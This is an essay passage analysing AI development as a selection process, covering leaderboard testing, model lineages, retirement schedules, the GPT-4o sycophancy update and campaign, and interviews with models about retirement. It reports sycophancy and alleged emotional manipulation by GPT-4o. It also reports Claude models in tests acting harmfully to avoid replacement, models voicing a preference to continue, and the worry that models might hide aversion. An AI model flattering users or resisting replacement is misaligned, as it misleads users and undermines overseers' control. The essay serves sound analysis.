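Suppose a developer tests 27 candidates whose scores are drawn from the same bell curve. The highest score will be, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If half the variance in scores reflects real differences between candidates and the rest is noise, the winner's expected real advantage is about 1 standard deviation, and the other half of its lead will, on average, disappear at the next test. If all the variance is noise, the whole lead will, on average, disappear.

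Extra candidates bring diminishing returns. The expected lead is 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two, 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.0 for the best of 27. Averaging four independent tests of each of the 27 candidates would cut the noise variance to a quarter and raise the expected real gain from 1 to about 1.26 standard deviations. Quadrupling the number of candidates would raise the gain about as much but would usually cost far more.

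The results of Chang and colleagues suggest that differences between checkpoints have very low heritability. Only 0.05 of the 1.33 points remained, or about 4%. That figure is probably too low, because they measured gains relative to the last checkpoint of each run, whereas the baseline in the breeder's equation is the average candidate.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into a score for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test many unreleased variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. The paper reports 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, 10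 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

To see how much luck could affect scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is unsurprising, since the margins of error were around 20 points each way, but a company that could publish only the higher score would have ranked four places higher with the same model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more variants, but they give inconsistent figures for its size, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and supplied the models for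 these trials.

The top score in private testing partly reflects luck, but variants also differ, and the votes help developers find one that voters really prefer. According to Singh and colleagues, developers typically finish with several candidates of similar overall quality that excel at different tasks, and a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one they choose. The Arena can therefore influence which variant a company releases and builds on.

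Even the part of a winner's lead that isn't noise is an advantage in winning votes on the Arena, which may help less elsewhere. Singh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. A winning score can therefore mislead both because it is noisy and because it measures a narrower quality than the one people want.

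### What a successor inherits

A developer who has chosen a model can continue training it. The new version starts with all the old version's weights, so it inherits what that version had learned, although further training can overwrite some of it. Continuing to train a single model is closer to an animal's learning than to reproduction. The process becomes more like reproduction when developers train several copies of the model in different ways and keep the best one.

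A developer can also train a successor from random weights instead of the old model's. The developer may still reuse the training data, often after removing examples that caused trouble, or the recipe, meaning the network's layout, the learning rate, the order of the training stages and the code that scores answers. In distillation, the developer trains the new model to match the old model's answers or its probabilities for each next word. The new model can learn only what those outputs carry, but this may include habits that nobody meant to pass on.

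The breeder's equation covers these cases if h² is replaced by the slope of the line that predicts the offspring's trait from the parent's. For a successor trained afresh, this slope is below 1 because some of the parent's lead was noise and some of its real advantage does not transfer. If half of the variance in scores is real and half of a real advantage passes to the successor, choosing the best of 27 candidates as the parent raises the successor's expected score by only about half a standard deviation.

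Developers sometimes select a recipe without intending to use the models that tested it. A large training run is too expensive to repeat for every candidate dataset. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers commonly train a small model on each dataset, rank the small models, and train the large model on the dataset that produced the best one. Dairy breeders do much the same with bulls. Because bulls give no milk, breeders choose them by their sisters' yields. The textbook chapter calculates that choosing animals by the yield of one full sister gives half the response of choosing them by their own yield.

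Small models predict the ranking of large ones better on some benchmarks than on others. Heineman and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 750 million weights on 25 different datasets, and checked how often their scores ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as the scores of billion-weight models. They also measured each benchmark's signal, the spread of scores between models, and its noise, the variation among the last few checkpoints of one run. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often the rankings agreed, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither measure did so alone. On one benchmark of science questions, a billion-weight model's accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points within its last 30 checkpoints, so a one-point lead on that benchmark is weak evidence that a dataset is better.

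How far the substitution claim meets its third test, that gains are inherited, therefore depends on how developers produce the next model. A model that they keep training inherits nearly all earlier gains, but when they train a successor from scratch, the gains carry over mostly through data, code and methods, and the new network has to learn the rest again.

### Family trees among shared models

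Hugging Face, a website where people share models, has the largest public record of which models people have made from which others. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models there and traced their lineage. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct offspring, of which 13 are compressed copies and five are fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18 have descendants.

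Laufer and colleagues compared related models by their metadata, such as licence, languages and task, and by their model cards, the documents that describe them. Fine-tuned models from the same family resembled one another much more than random pairs did, but two siblings usually resembled each other more than either resembled their parent. Random changes would take each sibling in a different direction and leave it closer to the parent than to the other sibling, so the siblings must have changed in similar ways.

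These shared changes have consistent directions. The licence changed in about 15% of cases, mostly from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence. The 20 most common licences can be ranked so that 84% of the changes run in the same direction. Models that list many languages tend to have offspring that list only English. A typical offspring's model card is half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have cards that mention automatic generation.

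This study examines models' labels, which may not reflect the models themselves. A model labeled as English-only may still answer in French, and fine-tuning software that fills in the same fields each time could make sibling models look alike regardless of their weights. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the drifts reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. But the drifts arise because many people make the same kind of change when they copy models, which does not require any model to outcompete another.

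The breeder's equation assumes that, without selection, a trait's average would stay the same from one generation to the next. This is often close to true in breeding, but developers deliberately change each new model. A trend across successive models is therefore not evidence of selection until someone has worked out what those changes would have done on their own.

### Selection around the training loop

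Selection can also happen during training. In population-based training, several networks train in parallel. At regular intervals, the computer replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights and settings such as the learning rate, and then randomly alters the settings. This copying forms an outer loop around gradient descent.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that adding an outer loop could bring out behaviour that the inner loop did not reward, with no change to the measure of performance. In one test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, choosing in each round to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. The inner loop counted only the current round's reward, so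 it should have taught the agents to defect. They almost always did so without an outer loop, but often cooperated when the outer loop was population-based training with a large population.

The outer loop copied habitual cooperators because they scored higher. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. This happened even when the outer loop compared the agents after every round, which left no time for an action's later benefits to count. An agent that tends to cooperate probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward is already higher.

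Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that reinforced actions according to the total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one round. Q-learning, an ordinary learning method with no outer loop, also produced cooperation 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, because its estimates reflected the correlation between past and present actions. Such behaviour can therefore emerge with or without an outer loop.

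Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers used the service more when the top article suited them. The recommender had to predict clicks, which is easier when readers are more predictable. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. This shows that selection among recommenders can favour those that change their audience, even when the training of each one ignores such changes. Because they built both effects on readers into the simulation, the result does not show how strong those effects are in real services.

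Their remedy was to rotate the learners through different copies of the environment, so that each agent's cooperation benefited whichever agent came next. This mostly restored the expected behaviour in the simple tests but did not work well for the news service. The problem can also arise without this training method, because a company that keeps whichever version of a product has the most satisfied users is running a similar outer loop by hand.

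### Selection on traits that nobody scored

In the prisoner's dilemma, the outer loop did score the effects of cooperation, if only indirectly. Selection can also change a trait that does not affect the score at all, provided the trait goes along with one that does. The textbook chapter gives an equation for this correlated response. If z is the scored trait and y is another trait, measured in the offspring, then

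change in y = S × Cov(z, y) / Var(z).

If tall plants tend to have thin stems for genetic reasons, a grower who selects only for height will get thinner stems too.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that produced this effect in AI agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each round they all received the same arithmetic problem, such as the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. They began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

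In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors cost nothing, but the agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that they produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero was bankrupt and left the population. To create its replacement, the model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The model's instructions were to vary the prompt, and they did not mention accuracy, length or money. The experiment was thus designed to include the variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction that the biologist Richard Lewontin listed as the conditions for selection.

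A neutral control had no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the experimenters replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The averages over ten runs of each condition were as follows.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
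| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

At first, the average agent lost similar amounts in both markets. It lost 215 units a round in the market that fined errors, where its accuracy was 37%, and 209 in the market that charged for tokens, where it used 309. An agent needed 80% accuracy to break even in the first market, and the average agent was well above that by the end. To break even in the second, an agent could use at most 100 tokens, and the average agent always used more. Bankruptcies therefore continued in that market at about two a round, and in eight of its ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

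When errors were penalized, the evolved prompts included advice such as "Double-check your calculations", whereas one prompt evolved under a token penalty instructed the agent "Do not write a single word". Language models do arithmetic more reliably when they write out the steps, so agents that stopped writing no longer got the right answers. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlation was about as strong within each condition. If a developer kept the agent that used the fewest tokens out of 27 such agents, its predicted accuracy, assuming a linear relationship, would be about 1.6 standard deviations below average.

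The population adapted because some prompts lasted and others disappeared, which did not require the agents to scheme. They did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

The neutral control checks whether copies drift without selection, the problem that arose with the Hugging Face families. In the control, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% though nothing favoured accurate agents. With only ten runs, neither this rise nor the rise in token use was statistically significant (p = 0.117 and 0.129 after correction for multiple tests). But Pilgrim and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out that rewriting itself tends to produce more elaborate prompts, which may explain some of the climb to 94%.

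Selection still explains most of the pattern. In the market where errors were fined, final accuracy was significantly higher than in the control (p = 0.041), even though the control replaced agents more than twice as often and so gave any drift more opportunity to build up. But the longer answers in that market could be due to drift alone (p = 0.212). The collapse in the other market is the firmest result, because accuracy and token use both fell far below the control's levels, in the opposite direction to any drift.

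The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the agents inherited prompts while the weights never changed. Pilgrim and colleagues also chose two traits they already knew were linked. In real systems, developers often will not know which traits are linked, so they will not know what else they are selecting.

Harm that selection doesn't measure can also fall on other people's agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played games in which each player gains by taking more than a fair share, but everyone does better if all hold back. Users could copy the model and the selfish or collective attitude of others who earned more. In larger groups, the population settled into mostly selfish play that left everyone poorly off. Users were copying those with higher payoffs, but a user's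 payoff did not include the losses their assistant imposed on others.

These results make the substitution claim's fourth test, about the range of conditions that count, harder to pass. A model can lose an unscored ability because nothing maintains it, but selection will remove the ability if it uses a resource that the score penalises. Most real AI systems face some penalty for using tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues expect inaccurate agents to fare badly wherever customers check the work, but in some fields checking is impossible or nobody does it, so nothing opposes the pressure towards wrong answers that use few tokens.

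## Release, user feedback and retirement

After a developer releases a model, its users also judge it. They rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, keep using the model or stop using it, pay or cancel, and complain in public. The developer can use these signals to train the next version, choose between candidate updates, or help decide which old models to keep running. Users also try a model in far more situations than any benchmark covers, which should help developer selection with the fourth test of the substitution claim, the range of conditions that count. But a model can earn good user ratings, like any other score, in ways that nobody wanted.

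### The update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version praised nearly everything users told it and went along with plainly dangerous decisions, a fault researchers call sycophancy. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the model by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, recounts that OpenAI withdrew the update within days and conceded that its answers had been overly supportive and insincere.

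OpenAI explained the causes in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automatic tests and an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version while the rest kept the old one. The results of both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

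*The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a harsher account, in which OpenAI's safety team flagged the flattery at once and the company released the model anyway. It adds that people who tested the update came back more often. The essay is second-hand, but in both accounts the signals from users were favourable and the warnings came from staff or expert testers.

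The ratings made flattering answers more common during training, and the model that gave them then did better in the A/B test. Both measured approval, and a second test offers little protection when it shares the bias of the first. Plant breeders call this kind of change a correlated response, because flattery spread by going along with a trait that OpenAI did score.

Public complaints after the update reached everyone provided the opposing pressure, which was absent from both scores. OpenAI then restored the previous version, something a lineage of organisms cannot do with an ancestor. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch. Later models would therefore have to pass tests for a harm that neither score had detected. This happened only because the flattery was conspicuous, and a milder form that pleased people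 without embarrassing them might have stayed.

### From the app to the archive

Retirement usually happens in stages, often starting with removal from the developer's app. Hong reported in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would leave the menu of Anthropic's app on 15 May 2026. Other companies' software could reach it through the application programming interface (API) until 30 November. The gap is longer for GPT-4o. It left ChatGPT in February 2026, and OpenAI will keep two versions on the API until January 2027.

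Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes how models are retired from its API. A legacy model receives no more updates. A deprecated model still works, but it has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. After that date, requests to the model fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for public models, and OpenAI gives at least six months for most of its own unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement. Google sometimes redirects requests to the replacement, so a customer's software may keep working but use a different model.

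Some users can still access a model after its official retirement date. Cloud companies such as Amazon set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they host, and OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and still offers it to every paying user of its app.

Developers normally keep a model's weights after retiring it. Caswell (2026) writes in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retirement "almost never means completely deleting the model". Deletion would be the only irreversible step, and companies say little about it. Google Cloud, for example, describes its retired models as permanently deactivated, which leaves open whether Google keeps the files.

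### Whether better models last longer

The companies' published dates suggest that better models do not stay in service longer, as they would if retirement selected for performance. For the ten models here, time in service is counted from release, or from the date in the version's name, to the end of normal API service.

| Model | Released | API service ends | Lifetime in months |
|---|---|---|---|
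| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version (Anthropic) | 22 October 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version (OpenAI) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
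| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version (Google) | 24 September 2024 | 24 September 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 2 |

Some weaker models stayed in service longer than stronger ones. Anthropic served Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, for twice as long as the far more capable Opus 4.1. OpenAI is shutting down GPT-5 a month before it shuts down a version of GPT-4o that is a year older. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks but kept serving the older 3.6 Flash and, to existing users, the Gemini 2.5 models from 2025. On 1 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced deprecations and automatic routing involving the 2.5 models and Gemini 4 Argon, which was then seven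 weeks old.

A model released in August 2026 can have a retirement date by now only if its developer withdrew it quickly. Any longer-lived models from that month are still running, so these dates don't show that quality shortens a model's life or that lifetimes are shrinking.

Age and quality are also hard to separate. Older models are usually worse, so retiring the oldest models looks much like retiring the worst. Models released together offer a better comparison. Google released the large Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small 1.5 Flash on the same day and retired them on the same day a year later, then did the same with the second version of each. Anthropic removed Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from its API together, and OpenAI is about to do the same with GPT-5 and its two smaller versions. The comparison is imperfect because a small model may be the best available at its price. Still, models of such different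 ability would be unlikely to retire on the same day so often if companies judged each on its merits.

Companies sometimes retire several generations of models at once. According to the tracker endoflife.date, Anthropic retired seven models on 6 November 2024, the oldest from March 2023. OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned models together with the base model they came from. Unlike an organism's offspring, which can outlive their parent, a fine-tuned model can therefore disappear because its base model is old, even if it does its job very well.

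Companies often set an approximate retirement date before they can know how a model will fare, though the date may shift a little. Anthropic publishes an earliest possible retirement date that falls about a year after a model's release. It retired Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 respectively 0, 32 and 62 days after the earliest dates it listed in early 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still in service in early December, seven weeks past its earliest date. An early copy of Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* lists a retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash exactly a year after its release, which Google later postponed by almost four months.

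The release of a new model usually triggers a retirement announcement. Google Cloud sets a retirement date once the next stable version is out, and Anthropic gave notice for Sonnet 4.5 two days after releasing Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's main stated reason is capacity. Every model in service needs processors with its weights loaded and staff to maintain its software, so costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of models, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025. OpenAI cited better reliability and a simpler choice of models as reasons for a group of shutdowns in 2026, in an email that a customer posted under the title *Deprecation notice*.

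Anima Labs, a research group that campaigns against retirements, rejects cost as a reason to retire models. Its founders argue that a model needs fewer processors as demand for it falls, and that cloud companies or a charitable foundation could host old models. They also say that the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in high demand when Anthropic retired it, ahead of many newer models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. If so, Anthropic kept the model available for no longer than the usual year despite its popularity and revenue.

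Governments can also remove a model for reasons other than poor performance. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, covered the episode in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

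Under the Price equation, selection changes a trait only to the extent that the trait covaries with fitness. If fitness means time in service and nearly every model gets one or two years regardless of its merits, fitness varies too little for selection to change any trait much. Performance matters mainly between generations, because a company retires a model once it has a better replacement. Retirement therefore does much worse than checkpoint selection on the substitution claim's first test, that continuation should depend on what the system does.

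### The campaign for GPT-4o

Users' attachment to a model is what is most likely to disrupt this schedule, and GPT-4o has inspired more attachment than any other model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. In an online question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, many users complained that the new model was worse and asked for the old one back. Altman agreed, and within days paying users could select GPT-4o again. He said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep older models.

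量子位 calls this the only victory of the Keep4o movement. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some emotional or sensitive messages with a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI described this as a safety measure and kept it. In January 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

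The campaigners disputed that figure. They said ChatGPT had for months switched people to GPT-5 by default, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and free users could not choose it at all. They had a point, because a usage figure collected this way partly measures the design of the menu, just as a count of an organism's offspring would partly measure the effect of fencing off most of its food. But the objection has limits, because the most devoted users were paying customers who could still find the menu, and they were evidently few compared with ChatGPT's whole audience.

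OpenAI kept to its planned retirement date for GPT-4o. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters, bringing hundreds of paper cranes and messages about how the model had helped them. As hopes of its return faded, supporters asked for less. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. A supporter's proposal of 7 October asked for only the finished weights, not the training data or methods. By 11 October, when OpenAI was preparing to remove the original May 2024 version from the API, a petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures, and a separate petition for the weights had 472. OpenAI had not responded to the demands.

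### Whether attachment shaped later models

User protests in August 2025 kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. But users' attachment would act as selection on later models only if those models also had more of the traits people loved in GPT-4o. There is some evidence that they did. In its retirement announcement, OpenAI wrote that feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and the settings for adjusting it.

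This is OpenAI's own account, written for customers it was about to disappoint. Even taken at face value, it describes design rather than selection. OpenAI heard what people missed, and its engineers set out to build more of it into the next model. The company did not report choosing the warmest of several candidates.

The same warmth also made later models less likely to inherit it. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and the plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed that November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. The lawsuits and the sycophancy episode gave OpenAI reasons to make later models less willing to please. Anyone looking for the effect of users' attachment in GPT-5.1 would have to separate it from this opposite pressure.

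A critic named Terre, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, took the campaign itself as evidence of danger. On this view, GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people that it changed their behaviour in ways that resisted its own retirement. Nothing in the argument requires the model to have wanted this. If developers keep the models that users fight for, traits that make users fight will last longer, whatever produced them. (A model that charmed people in order to stay in service would be a different and more worrying case.)

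The effect looks small so far. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in the app for another half a year, then retired it. People also grow attached to models without GPT-4o's reputation. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, fans complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior. Users may partly be defending whichever model they are used to, in which case their loyalty would favour no particular trait.

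Claude Opus 3 is the clearest exception, because its character affected whether its service continued. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available after retirement because of what it calls the model's honesty, emotional sensitivity and playfulness, and because many people inside and outside the company loved it. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

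### How retirement can reach a successor

Retirement cannot improve the model it removes. Training corrects the weights that produced a bad answer, but retirement leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it can only have an effect through other models.

Death shapes a species by removing some organisms before they can reproduce. Retirement usually comes too late to affect later AI models in this way. By the time Anthropic gave notice of Sonnet 4.5's retirement, it had already trained and released the recommended replacement, so anything the newer model inherited from older ones was already in it. Similarly, an annual plant dies in autumn however well it has grown, and it affects later generations through the seed it has already set. For AI models, the equivalent of setting seed is the developer's earlier choice of which weights, data and methods to build on.

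Retirement can still have indirect effects. It frees processors for new models, and developers learn from the complaints what people valued. Anima Labs argues that it also affects later models through their training data, which can include accounts of how earlier models were treated and what those models said about it. In the group's view, harsh treatment now makes later models less cooperative. Such passages are a tiny part of any training set, though, and their influence is hard to separate from that of much older stories about machines and shutdown.

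Anima Labs also denies that a successor continues its predecessor in any useful sense. It describes large changes between generations of Claude, often with visible breaks in style and values, and notes that a new model does not inherit the relationships people had with the old one. This somewhat weakens the organisation's own worry, because the less of a model's character passes to the next, the less anyone can shape later characters by choosing which models to keep.

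### Preserved weights and retirement interviews

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it used heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons for concern about retirement: some users value particular models, researchers lose access to them, models may behave dangerously when they face replacement, and, most speculatively, models may have interests that retirement harms. Storing the weights costs little and makes it possible to bring a model back later, but does not itself restore anyone's access.

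Anima Labs accepts that keeping a retired model's weights has real value but denies that it is enough, because users move on and other software takes over the model's work while it is in storage. A model restored years later would no longer have its former users or role. The group also says that being able to restore a model is worth little if nobody ever does.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expresses about how the company should develop future models, but it does not commit to acting on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardize the interview procedure and give more help to users who would miss the model. Anthropic adopted a standard procedure and published a support page, *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*.

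Opus 3 told its interviewers that it was at peace with retiring and hoped its "spark" would endure in later models. It also expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, the model agreed, and the company began reviewing and posting the model's weekly essays. Anthropic acknowledges that the interview setting and a model's trust in the company can bias its answers. The sceptical essay *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* asks drily whether the interviewer was surprised that Opus 3 did not rail against losing its job after only two years.

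If a developer did act on such preferences, a retiring model would influence its successors by stating what they should be like. Among organisms, only people can do something similar, by writing wills. For now the effect is slight, and the recorded preferences concern procedures and publishing more than the training of new models.

### How models respond to the prospect of retirement

Anthropic reports that in tests some Claude models have acted harmfully to avoid replacement when the scenario gave them no other recourse. Outside such scenarios, the largest collection of evidence on models' attitudes is Still Alive, an archive of 630 interviews in which Anima Labs asked 14 Claude models about the end of their own service. All the current models expressed a preference for continuing and an aversion to ending. The group found this stable across interviewers with very different dispositions,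 which makes it less likely that a sympathetic interviewer prompted it. However, Anthropic's own interviews produced calmer answers, so the way the question is raised may still affect the responses.

Newer Claude models are significantly less averse to retirement than older ones, according to Starlight (2026) in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written on behalf of Anima Labs. Starlight suspects that the models are adapting to an unhealthy relationship with the company that makes them, and that this adaptation harms their thinking and emotional life.

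A simpler explanation is that Anthropic trained the models to be calmer. The company has said that it deals with shutdown avoidance partly by training models to relate to such situations more positively. This would explain the decline without any hidden injury, but the training might have either removed the aversion or taught the models to stop expressing it. Anima Labs warns that the second result would mislead anyone studying the models' preferences or safety.

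Newer models may also have less reason to object to retirement, since those trained since late 2025 could have read the promise to preserve their weights. *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* argues that, if developers keep its weights, a model whose values concern the outside world has far more at stake in whether AI development goes well than in how long it stays deployed.

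Retirement itself probably didn't cause the decline in aversion. The schedule removed averse and calm models alike, usually after their successors were already out, so it had little chance to favour the calm ones. The decline also fits poorly with another of Anima Labs' arguments, that models without a drive to preserve themselves may perform worse and lose out in the market, because Anthropic's models have become more capable as their aversion fell. They might have improved even faster with the aversion intact, but any loss of capability has been too small to stop the decline.

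Interviews alone cannot show whether newer models are less averse to retirement or only less likely to express it, because their answers would be equally calm in either case. Anthropic has the models' weights, so it could check whether the internal activity that accompanied older models' objections still appears when newer models discuss their own retirement.

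## Whether developer selection is natural selection

Training, checkpoint choice and retirement filter AI systems in different ways and with different strengths. Several researchers describe the whole process as evolution by natural selection, and some infer that it will produce AI systems that try to ensure their own survival. If they are right, developer selection is the same kind of pressure that shapes organisms, and the substitution claim is stronger than it has looked so far. Whether they are right depends on what natural selection requires and what is supposed to be evolving.

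### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin (1970) gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ (variation), their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that affect fitness (heredity). These conditions don't require genes or living things, so they can apply to languages, companies or software. In AI, the population could consist of running instances, weights, lineages or training recipes, and whether developer selection is natural selection depends on which of these is meant.

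A running instance is one copy of a model at work, such as the one answering a particular user. Instances of a model share the same weights and differ only in the text they are processing. Some do better than others, but an instance normally ends with its conversation and leaves no offspring. There is therefore no heredity unless someone arranges for instances to pass on a prompt or notes, as in the simulated market of arithmetic agents.

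Copies of a weights file have perfect heredity but no variation, so they cannot evolve. But checkpoints vary, and a developer who continues training the best one passes on everything in its weights, including what it learned most recently. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) classifies the inheritance of learned improvements as Lamarckian, after Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

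Lineages fit Lewontin's conditions better. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a whole trained model as the organism, its training as development, and fine-tuning, distillation and next-generation training as reproduction. Lineages meet the conditions if descendants inherit much of their parents' structure, if lineages differ in what they pass on, and if developers are more likely to copy, keep or build on the models that do well in use. The proof matches each of these assumptions to a condition, so the result applies to real companies only if they satisfy the assumptions.

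Developers can keep using a training recipe after they retire the weights it produced. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts this reuse as heredity, because a model trained from scratch still resembles earlier ones if it has the same architecture, data and training environment. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects that heritable variation does not occur naturally in today's AI, since most models are single entities that cannot generate variants. This is true of an individual model, but engineers supply the variants in a lineage of models.

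In AI development, it is mostly the lineage or the training recipe that evolves, while users talk to an instance. A trait can help a lineage continue without helping any of its members continue.

### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. In 2009, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that populations can be more or less Darwinian, and that each relevant feature can be an axis of a "Darwinian space". Most animal species lie near the fully Darwinian corner. Most computer viruses lie further away because they spread at different rates but do not mutate. Empires also lie further away because they grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, places AI development in this space.

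Natural selection depends partly on the fidelity of copying, which must be high enough to preserve improvements but low enough to supply new variants. Animal and plant cells generally make at most one error per ten billion base pairs of DNA copied. In AI development, fidelity is either too high or too low. A copied file normally has no errors, while a successor trained from random weights may share little with its predecessor except the training recipe.

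Developer selection also differs from natural selection in the size of its steps. Mutation and recombination mostly make small genetic changes, so a species changes gradually. Developers can change a model's architecture, data and training method all at once. A random change that large would almost certainly ruin an organism, but engineers have some idea of what their changes will do. The more of a model's ability comes from such redesign, the less of it needs to be attributed to selection.

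Organisms inherit mainly from their parents, although bacteria often take up genes from unrelated neighbours. AI companies constantly borrow from their rivals, and some publish weights that anyone can build on, so AI lineages mix. Boudry and Friederich conclude that this weakens natural selection. The mixing matters less to the substitution claim, because a useful method can spread through imitation as well as through descent. But the lineage that had the method first gains less of an advantage.

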